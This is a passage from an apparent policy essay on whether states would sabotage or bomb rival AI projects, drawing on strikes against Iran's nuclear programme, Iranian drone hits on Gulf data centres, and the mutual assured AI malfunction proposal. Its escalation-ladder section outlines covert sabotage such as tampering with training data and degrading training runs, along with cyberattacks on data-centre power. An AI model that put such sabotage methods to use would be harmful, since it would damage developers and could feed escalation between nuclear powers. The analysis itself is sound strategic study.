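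Later estimates were closer to the leaked one. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a weapon in about three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to officials who spoke anonymously to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*). By the midpoints of these ranges, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need.

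The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to prevent it from getting a bomb. Two months later, the estimate had not changed. American forces mostly attacked conventional weapons, Iran's leaders and its arms industry, and some analysts thought few important nuclear targets remained that could be hit easily and safely. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

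The most important part of Iran's nuclear programme is its highly enriched uranium, which is small in volume and easy to move. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. As long as Iran has this material, destroying more buildings may add little to the delay.

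The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report described in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Israel and the United States believe Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, and by early November Trump was considering bombing it too.

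Iran says that inspections can't resume until the security consequences of the attacks have been dealt with. Its Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, now says Iran needs to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Lebanon24's *طهران تربط التفتيش النووي بضمانات أمنية.. والوكالة الدولية تحذّر*. Without inspections, an attacker that hopes to strike again if the programme recovers will find it harder to tell whether it has recovered.

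Some experts think that the attacks achieved more than the intelligence estimates suggest. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks that this made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He thinks attacks can destroy know-how, though not knowledge. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than four decades, told Israel National News in *The threat from Isfahan* that years of attacks had substantially delayed Iran. Still, he wasn't sure that the military damage would delay it by more than another two or three years, because Iran has the people, the knowledge and most of the equipment it needs.

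The American estimates are of how long Iran would take to build a bomb if it decided to. The figure can stay at nine months for years if Iran doesn't decide to build one. An AI laboratory is already working as fast as it can, so a six-month delay would start to run out immediately.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who later wrote the essay on the pre-AGI zone, studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do this if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Whether a state attacks seems to depend heavily on how dangerous it thinks the other country would be with a bomb.

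The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so two of these conditions would hold whichever of them led in AI. But both have nuclear weapons, which none of the target states in the study had. The findings are therefore more useful for judging who would feel threatened than whether they would act on that fear.

Some smaller attacks have targeted nuclear-armed states. In 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme about five years earlier, but had failed because it could not reach the isolated computers that ran the programme. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had already been at war for more than three years, and Russia was using those bombers to fire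 conventional missiles at Ukraine. A surprise peacetime attack on an AI project that a great power thinks will decide its future would be far more provocative.

### What an attack on an AI project would have to destroy

A state could secretly interfere with a training run, attack a project's computers over a network, physically attack its data centres, or put pressure on the supply of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues include most of these methods in a regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would choose between milder and harsher responses. The time each method gained would depend on which part of the project it damaged and how easily the leader could replace that part.

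A trained model is nearly impossible to destroy because a laboratory can keep copies in several places. The model consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Iran's enriched uranium was also hard to destroy because it was small enough to hide, but Iran had a limited supply.

Know-how would be nearly as hard to remove. Several companies employ people who can train a leading model, and much of their knowledge is written down in code. Killing researchers, as Israel killed Iranian scientists, would mean murdering civilians in a nuclear-armed country, and seems more likely to start a war than to stop the research.

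Chips and the buildings that house them are easier to damage. A laboratory needs them to train its next model and run its existing ones, and it can't put a one-gigawatt site into a tunnel as easily as Iran could move centrifuges. Chips may also become more important as the project advances. A laboratory that loses its data centres still has its human researchers, but if AI systems are doing most of the research, it loses most of its workforce too. An attack would therefore hurt the leader most in the late stage, which outsiders are least able to recognise.

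### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence of what weapons do to data centres comes from the Gulf. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain by landing nearby. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*, based on Associated Press reporting, quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Data centres usually rely on fences and guards, which are no use against drones.

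More than six months later, the facilities were still mostly offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, counts more than 130 computing services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each. In September Amazon said it could not recover resources held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is one or more data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, drawing on Reuters, reports that damage to a second Bahrain zone in April took the whole region offline, and that Amazon told customers this was more than its systems were designed to withstand.

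After the first strikes, Amazon advised customers to move, and most did so before the Bahrain region failed completely. Some banking apps and company services went down in the meantime. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that customers used backups where they had them. The damaged buildings were out of service for at least half a year, but much of the work done in them moved elsewhere within weeks.

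An AI laboratory might find it harder to move. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, and few sites have that many to spare. The *Wall Street Journal* article says that AI data centres are usually much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. It also says that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, and at that price replacing the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle would cost more than $50 billion. The UAE is considering spreading out its planned AI facilities, building them underground and making them resistant to blasts, all of which would raise the cost.

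Fear of attack may also slow a programme down. In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease on the Emirati AI complex. One analyst compared data centres in the region to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two is enough to scare off the rest. A government that believed its survival depended on AI would be less likely to be deterred.

The strikes show less about escalation, because Iran was already at war with the United States and hitting an American company's servers in a third country added little to the danger. Hitting a data centre in the United States or China during peacetime would carry a greater risk of escalation. Iran also wasn't trying to stop anyone from building powerful AI, as the sites it hit mostly ran ordinary computing for banks and other businesses.

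### How long a physical attack might delay the leader

A leader whose computing power is growing fast can quickly replace what it loses. Suppose its total capacity doubles every ten months, the rate at which the record for a single site has been growing, according to Epoch AI. In the next ten months it will then add as much capacity as it has now. Even if an attack destroyed every working data centre, the leader would be back at its old level in ten months, as long as its construction sites survived and new chips kept arriving. Recovery would take about six months if the attack destroyed half the capacity, and just over three if it destroyed a quarter.

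The delay also shrinks over time. Twenty months after losing all its capacity, the leader would have three times its original capacity instead of the planned four, leaving it only about four months behind schedule. A smaller attack might not delay a leader that also serves customers. If its research used only a third of its chips, it could lose up to two-thirds of them and continue the research by cutting off its customers, though it would lose the revenue they bring in.

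An attacker could do better by cutting off new chips as well. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC, the largest of them, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and needed about four years to bring it into full production. Even a rich state can't quickly rebuild its chip supply by itself, which makes chips the part of an AI project that most resembles Syria's reactor.

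The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. These controls probably slow Chinese developers, but smuggling and exemptions weaken the controls, and DeepSeek has shown how much a laboratory can do with less computing power. A blockade of Taiwan or an attack on its chip plants could delay an American leader in AI by years. It would also deprive the attacker of chips if the attacker relied on the same plants, and it could start the war that sabotage was meant to avoid.

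### What a delay is worth

Fearon's model gives an estimate of how much risk a delay would justify. Suppose the rival gets half the prize each year while the two sides are evenly matched, and a tenth once the leader has its advantage. As before, a year's possession of the whole prize is worth 1, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Delaying the leader by one year is then worth 0.4 to the rival, and by two years 0.76. Stopping it forever would be worth 4, the earlier example's limit on the cost of war.

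If nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000, as before, an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one would have to delay the leader by nearly three years to be worth the risk. A six-month delay, like the one American intelligence attributes to the 2025 strikes on Iran, would justify a risk of only about one in 5,000. The attacker could strike again each time the leader recovered, but each strike would again risk nuclear war.

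This may make short delays look less useful than they are. If the rival is only six months behind, a six-month delay lets the rival catch up, and it might then reach decisive AI first. Holding nine-tenths of the prize forever instead of one-tenth would be worth 8, which would justify a much greater risk. A six-month delay to Iran's nuclear programme could not have had this effect, because its attackers were not racing it to the bomb. The United States has nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them.

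However, if the rival has its own AI project, the leader can attack the rival's data centres in return. If this causes the same delay, the leader's lead will be as long as it was before. Iran couldn't delay an Israeli or American bomb in return for the strikes on Natanz, whereas the United States and China could both damage each other's AI projects. An attacker would be better off if nobody could prove it was responsible, but its role is harder to hide in a larger attack.

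Even supporters of slowing AI down disagree about whether sabotage would work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a future in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it. They rate the risk of war as high, the same as for an American national project to dominate AI, but think the risk of losing control of the technology would be lower than under such a project. They leave open how effective different kinds of sabotage would be and whether they would lead to escalation. They think sabotage is probably feasible now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

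The table gives rough judgments for an attack on a nuclear-armed leader with several large data centres. The delays for physical attacks assume that the leader's capacity doubles every ten months. The delays for other kinds of attack are much less certain.

| Kind of attack | Closest precedent | Likely delay | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret interference with a training run | None publicly confirmed | Weeks to a few months | Low if the leader takes it for an ordinary failure |
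| Cyberattack on a project's computers | Stuxnet | Months, perhaps more if the leader is slow to find the cause | Moderate, and higher if the attack also disrupts hospitals or banks |
| Physical attack on one data centre | Iranian strikes in the Gulf | About three months if it held a quarter of the leader's capacity | High |
| Physical attack on most data centres | Strikes on Iran in June 2025 | Six to ten months, but longer if construction sites are hit too | Very high |
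| Restrictions on chip exports | American controls on sales to China | Uncertain, since smuggling and better algorithms can make up for part of the loss | Low, as they are already in use |
| Blockade or destruction of chip plants | None | Years, probably for the attacker as well | Very high |

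## Which state has the most reason to strike

Most of the argument so far concerns a state that is falling behind. But Burdette and Demelash, who studied the risk of preventive attack over AGI for the research organisation RAND, found that the leading state was more likely to launch one.

### When leaders would consider an attack

In an issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four main variables in RAND's framework. Three resemble premises already discussed: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, and how much it would harm the attacker. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, because they expect either a war or excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

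The fourth variable helps to explain why nobody worries that Japan will sabotage American data centres. Japan would also lose ground if the United States built AGI alone, but its leaders don't expect the Americans to use it to destroy them. China's leaders have less reason to be confident of that. A summit or an election could change this variable within weeks, much faster than the balance of computing power could change.

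Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to get there. If the gains are explosive, the leading state can't easily offer the follower anything of equal value in return, and if they come quickly, it has little time to try. If the advantage lasts, the follower can't wait and catch up later. In the earlier example of a sudden jump in power, giving the follower a 20 per cent chance of catching up each year meant that the jump had to be more than twice as probable before war became worthwhile. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it still has time.

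The 2025 working paper concludes that preventive *war* is more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. What seems to be a later version of the same study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, draws the same conclusion about preventive *attacks*. Both versions judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but an attack need not lead to war. For example, Syria did not retaliate when Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. The probability of attack could therefore be considerably higher than the probability of war.

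### The state that gets AGI first

*Superpowers and AGI* (Stokes et al., 2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the approach to AGI into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. A trailing state would have most reason to attack in the second phase, before its rival succeeds. In the third phase, the state that has AGI might attack to keep its rival from getting it too.

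The size of the power shift doesn't explain why the third phase would be more dangerous. Suppose AGI gives the leader a 0.9 chance of winning a war, but its rival will build its own within a year and restore even odds. The leader is now the declining state and stands to lose as much as its rival lost by falling behind. But a state with a monopoly on AGI can probably set the terms of any bargain, which makes peace worth more to it. If next year is worth 0.9 times as much as this one, as before, the leader gains by attacking only if war would destroy less than about 26 per cent of the prize. The limit was 76 per cent for a state about to fall behind that had to accept the other side's terms. If the rival takes three years to catch up, the leader's limit falls to about 21 per cent.

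The leader therefore has reason to strike only if it expects much smaller losses than the follower would accept, and AGI might reduce its losses that far. AGI could help it break into the rival's networks, choose targets and limit the damage from retaliation. The leader would also know from using AGI what it can do, whereas a follower has to act on a forecast. Having built AGI, the leader would have a better idea of how close its rival was.

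AGI could also give the leader more reason to strike just to buy time. A year's delay is worth as much to the leader as to a follower, but AGI could make the leader's strike less likely to cause a nuclear war. If it cut that risk from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, the strike would need to gain the leader only six months to be worthwhile, instead of nearly three years.

The history of attacks on nuclear programmes fits this pattern. States have usually attacked from a position of strength, when they could bear the consequences. Israel and the United States bombed the programmes of countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak is an exception, though Iran and Iraq were already at war. However, we can't infer from this record whether a state with AGI would attack a rival with nuclear weapons.

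There are also good reasons to expect a leader to hold back, as Truman did while only the United States had the atomic bomb. In an IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which almost guarantees that its holder gets its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets it do so with negligible losses. A leader with only a decisive advantage might prefer to trade with China and spend its resources on rapid growth at home. But Delaney also suggests that the United States might have to at least partly disempower China in advance, to stop it from becoming a threat after it caught up. Burdette and Demelash describe the same preventive motive.

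A monopoly on AGI might not last long enough for a government to act on that motive. Epoch AI estimates that American frontier models lead China's by a matter of months. In that time, the US government would have to recognise that one of its companies had AGI, conclude that this was decisive, and decide to attack a nuclear-armed country. Washington took 14 months, from July 1963 to September 1964, to decide against an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear programme.

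### China as the state behind

Delaney mostly considers the opposite case, in which the United States leads and China must decide how to respond. He estimates a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives a 42 per cent chance of both.

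Delaney's estimate is much higher than RAND's, but Burdette and Demelash judge how likely war is, while Delaney counts any sabotage that causes a long enough delay. Even so, 60 per cent seems too high. By the earlier calculation, the United States could replace half of its computing capacity in about six months. China would have to do a great deal of damage to cause a delay that long, and would find it hard to do so secretly.

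Delaney's list of possible attacks begins with cyberattacks on training runs, followed by untraceable sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage connections to the power grid. More extreme options are killing researchers, firing conventional missiles at data centres and, finally, using nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

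A conventional missile strike would be especially risky for China. Delaney points out that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, don't seem to allow a strike on the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear. If China fired some at data centres in Virginia, American officers would have minutes to guess whether the warheads were nuclear. The United States could use aircraft and conventional bombs, as it did in Iran in 2025, though Chinese air defences would be much harder to get through. So even if both governments had equally strong motives to strike, the United States would have more ways to do it without appearing to start a nuclear war.

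China also has less reason to attack if it can follow closely behind the leader. Delaney thinks China may believe it can, particularly if takeoff is fairly slow or if it can still steal American models late in the process. However, even with the same models, China may not have enough chips to compete. By limiting its supply of chips, American export controls slow China's AI projects, but they also make waiting less attractive to China and sabotage more attractive.

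China would also find it hard to trust an American promise of restraint. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it thought were challenging its core interests. Chinese leaders who feared this would worry about their own survival in power as well as their country's position, and might accept greater risks than the public would.

### Russia and other outsiders

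Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, according to Delaney, because it has no other way to compete. It also has little AI infrastructure to lose, so the United States couldn't do comparable damage by attacking Russian data centres. It would have to retaliate in some other way, perhaps against something Russia valued more.

But Russia would gain little from delaying only one of the two leaders. If China is six months behind the United States, a one-year delay to the American project postpones the first decisive AI by only six months, and China gets it first. Russian leaders might prefer that result, since China is their partner, but China also has a much larger economy than Russia and shares a long border with it. To delay both countries, Russia would have to sabotage China too.

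Russia also has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. If Fearon is right that AI can't overcome well-protected nuclear weapons, Russia's survival isn't at stake, and it has much less reason to take a serious risk. It would be more likely to try sabotage it could deny.

Such sabotage might be dangerous mainly because the victim could blame the wrong country. An American laboratory that found malicious code in a training run would probably suspect China first. In a crisis between the United States and China, a Russian operation could then lead the United States to retaliate against China, which would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

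Outsiders could also become targets. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses a game-theoretic model of the race to argue that cumulative risks, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The United States and China might then agree to keep AGI from everyone else. Kennedy had something similar in mind when he sounded out Khrushchev about China's nuclear programme.

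### What the CNAS study proposed

Americans have also discussed attacking China in case it gets ahead. In September 2026, a TechRadar article headlined *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that advice to Stokes, who had published the CNAS study on 27 August.

None of the nine recommendations in the study's summary is to bomb China. The closest is to run a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how they might try to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal China's AGI technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda.

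The body of the study includes military strikes as one of several options. TechRadar quotes Stokes calling kinetic attack "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His sentence about sabotage refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", so it seems to describe what either country might do if it were behind. Stokes explicitly makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive, although TechRadar reports that the study treats it as inevitable.

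Still, the headline had some basis. Stokes wants American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Planning might show officials how dangerous a strike would be, but it would also give a president a new option. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be reckless to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them in the future.

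The study also contains a good argument against striking. According to CNAS, a state with AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. It might not always find them. In that case, a strike that delayed China's AGI by a year would gain less than a year of safety from Chinese dominance, while its risks would stay the same. Stokes also warns that the four phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. An American president might then have to order a strike without knowing whether China was close to AGI, already had it, or was years away.

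Global Times, a newspaper published by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded angrily to the study. It called the study "highly inflammatory" and said that using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It noted that former officials had founded CNAS, and it warned that the study's ideas could enter official policy. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

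Some of this was unfair to Stokes. He was describing how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons when he spoke of working "backwards from the science to the policy implications", but the newspaper took the remark as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Global Times also wrote of a "preemptive strike", whereas bombing a data centre because China might soon have AGI would be preventive.

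A newspaper's response is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. But if they read the study the same way, they have more reason to believe that conflict with the United States is inevitable, which is the fourth variable in RAND's framework. They might also decide to hide or disperse their data centres. That would make a strike less likely to succeed, but American intelligence would also find it harder to confirm that China was not close to AGI.

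### Taiwan

AI could also lead to war by making an existing dispute worse, without anyone first attacking an AI project. Taiwan is the most likely place for this. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might defend it.

China might go to war over Taiwan earlier if it expected AI to strengthen the American position there. Imagine that taking the island is worth 10 to China's leaders, that the damage from a war would be 4 on the same scale, and that they have an even chance of winning. War is then worth 1 to them. As long as they expect the odds to stay the same or improve, they can put off the decision and hope to get the island peacefully. But if they expect American AI to cut their chance to 0.3 within a few years, war would then be worth −1, and they would have to fight now or give up the option. AI could have this effect just by making American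 submarines, drones or missile defences noticeably better in one part of the Pacific, without threatening China's survival or its nuclear weapons.

Concessions might not help much either. Taiwan's chip plants make it a source of strength to whoever controls it, like the territory in Fearon's 1996 model. If the United States accepted Chinese control of Taiwan to avoid a war, China might gain the plants, or at least deny their output to American companies. An American president who thought AI would settle the contest between the two countries would therefore be less willing to compromise over Taiwan than one who saw it as a distant democracy with useful factories.

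Export controls have also made Chinese AI companies rely more on domestic chips and less on Taiwan's most advanced ones, so a blockade of Taiwan would now probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. New American chip plants will gradually reduce this advantage, which gives China another reason not to wait.

However, a war over Taiwan would do China great harm even if it won, and its leaders have wanted the island for more than 75 years without attacking it. AI would become a main reason for war only if it shifted the local military balance a lot and China's leaders noticed. It seems more likely to be one of several reasons, like Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914.

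AI projects would be at much greater risk once fighting had started. Delaney says that attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if hostilities had already begun over Taiwan. A government that had never planned a preventive attack on a data centre might then bomb one as part of the war, as Iran did in the Gulf.

### Whether the governments believe in AGI

A government that doesn't expect AGI to transform the balance of power has little reason to attack a project that might produce it. In his testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI.

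Stokes reaches a less definite conclusion. He considers four interpretations of China's approach and thinks the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

If Chan is right, the United States may have no Chinese AGI project to attack, and China's leaders would have little reason to attack an American one if they thought its owners were exaggerating. But Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can lead to superintelligence. If these doubts persist and turn out to be wrong, American success could surprise China. Its leaders would then have to choose a response quickly, or find it was too late to respond.

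This difference in beliefs is another reason to take RAND's finding seriously. The United States is ahead, and its officials and companies talk more openly about a decisive lead than China's do, so it is easier to imagine an American government that has AGI and wants to keep it from China than a Chinese government that attacks because it expects the Americans to get it. But many American officials may also regard superintelligence as science fiction, even if they talk about winning.

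Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but saying little means hoping that powerful AI will bring stability when it arrives. Clark thinks the usual answer, that leaders should of course know, is less conclusive than it sounds. But leaders who knew little about AGI would be less prepared to prevent accidents with it or to negotiate limits on it with China.

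## How mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to work

Clark's dilemma would be easier if leaders who came to believe in AGI already had a plan other than attacking. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Dan Hendrycks said he wanted "at least something lying around" for when leaders reach that belief. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

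*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction as an alternative to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Under that project, the United States would build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, thought this plan relied on a long American lead that no longer existed. He also thought the project could not be kept secret, because a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert would be visible to satellites and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

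### Why the leader would hold back

The proposal starts from the fears that the leader will use superintelligence to dominate its rivals or will lose control of it. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the leader to keep control. Even an ally like Britain, which might not mind American dominance much, would be as threatened by a runaway American system as China would.

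Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond by sabotaging the project, or threatening to. The leader can foresee this, so it should decide that a bid for sole dominance isn't worth making. Delaney's version, written for IAPS, makes this last step a separate premise, that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant mainly to deter what its proponents call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. Hendrycks gave the example of a company that replaces about 200 researchers with 100,000 AI copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person. In theory, that is the labour of 10 million researchers, or 50,000 times what the company had before. The real gain would be much smaller, because the copies would have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.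 But even a small fraction of the theoretical gain would be a huge change, and Hendrycks suggested that superintelligence might follow about a year later.

He doesn't expect every dangerous capability to provoke sabotage. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would mainly help terrorists, since great powers have little use for biological weapons. The United States and China would therefore have reason to cooperate to limit its spread. They would have more reason to sabotage an AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or one that sped up weapons research in general.

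### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe actions. A state that climbs it one step at a time gives its opponent a chance to stop before things get worse. The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe starts with espionage, which does no damage by itself but shows a state which projects to worry about and where they are vulnerable. Hendrycks thinks American companies are so easy to spy on that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack, an office messaging program, could let a foreign agency read most of what their researchers write to each other. The agency could also break into a few executives' phones or put pressure on researchers who have family in China.

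The next step is covert sabotage. An insider or a hacker could tamper with training data, or interfere with training so that the finished model is worse than it should be. If the leader mistakes this for an ordinary failure, the rival gains time with little risk of retaliation. But an attack the leader doesn't notice can't deter it, so a rival that wants to send a warning has to let the leader at least suspect sabotage.

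Overt cyberattacks are easier to notice. They might disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it, and Hendrycks thinks shutting down the power plant would usually be enough. Kinetic attacks are the next step, but he regards them as "pretty needless". If everything else failed, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI, and the dispute would become an ordinary confrontation between nuclear powers.

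The ladder is supposed to make it less likely that a state will have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre. The lower steps are useful only if states prepare them in advance, so Hendrycks wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI projects and to develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants around them.

### How to keep the threats from causing a war

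States might sabotage each other's AI projects without any agreed rules and misread each other's actions. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other. A leader who knows that a rival usually responds to a suspicious project by shutting off its power is less likely to mistake a blackout for the start of a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes building data centres away from cities. This resembles the nuclear strategy of city avoidance, in which each side would aim its weapons at the other's military bases instead of its cities. If a data centre shares a power plant with a city, a cyberattack on the plant also cuts off power to homes and hospitals. An attack on a remote site with its own power supply would do much less harm, so the threat would be easier to believe and an attack would be less likely to lead to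 a larger war.

More surprisingly, *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states not harden their AI projects against sabotage. The idea draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. If a state buried its data centres or made them impossible to hack, its rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance. Its motive could be hard to judge, however. The UAE is considering underground AI facilities because of Iranian drones, but these would also protect a project from anyone who wanted to stop it.

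As a model for transparency, they point to the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The equivalent for AI would include inspections of data centres. Such treaties can be hard to maintain, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020. Hendrycks is also fairly relaxed about espionage, because he thinks securing American companies against a superpower would take many years, make them less competitive and leave rivals more suspicious.

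### A prediction and a recommendation

Delaney points out that people responding to the proposal have confused two conclusions that the original paper defends. The first is the descriptive claim that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone, because others will sabotage its projects or threaten to. The second is a recommendation to try to bring about the safest likely path, in which the United States and China improve their AI slowly and together while each remains able to sabotage the other.

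A person could accept the description and reject the recommendation. For example, an American official might believe that China would sabotage a Manhattan Project and conclude that the two countries urgently need a treaty, not better ways to attack each other's data centres. Someone else could accept only the recommendation. China may have no plans for sabotage, but the United States might still be more cautious if it believed China did.

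Mutual assured AI malfunction is best read as a prediction about what governments will do once they take superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default regime, which sounds like a claim about the present, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the dynamic may soon exist and that they aren't advocating attacks. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world "might be at later" and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar.

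Some of what the prediction requires already exists. Today's AI projects are vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rivals' AI, or military hackers to prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job. But a government that has prepared an attack may not have decided when it would use it, and a threat can't deter the leader if nobody has made it or hinted at it.

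### The other two parts of the strategy

The threat of sabotage might deter a government but is much less likely to deter a terrorist group. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the paper's nonproliferation plan for keeping dangerous AI away from such groups. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, and companies would protect model weights as if they were classified intelligence. Developers would build in safeguards against malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences.

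Nonproliferation would also simplify deterrence, because fewer countries and groups could build a threatening system. But it seems to conflict with Hendrycks's tolerance of espionage, under which a company is supposed to stop a criminal group from stealing its model but not necessarily a superpower. The two are compatible only if superpowers keep what they steal to themselves. Hendrycks thinks they would have good reason to do so with biological capabilities, since an engineered disease could harm them too.

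The third part of the strategy is competitiveness. Hendrycks doesn't expect companies to slow down voluntarily and wants countries to keep competing in areas such as robotics, chips and drones. The paper also recommends using AI more widely in the armed forces, writing laws for AI agents and limiting the political damage from automation. Its most urgent recommendation may be to build more chip plants in the United States. Hendrycks says many forecasters see at least a 20 per cent chance that China will invade Taiwan this decade, which would end the American advantage in computing power.

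In their Time article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt call superintelligence a "wicked problem", meaning one that keeps changing and has no final solution. They present nonproliferation and investment in American industry as supplements to deterrence.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks says the main similarity is that both sides are vulnerable. He sees the same vulnerability in cyberspace, where China could probably take down part of the American power grid but would have to expect the United States to do the same in return. However, mutual assured AI malfunction works quite differently from nuclear deterrence.

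| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The enemy's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and more if that fails |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole dominance of AI |
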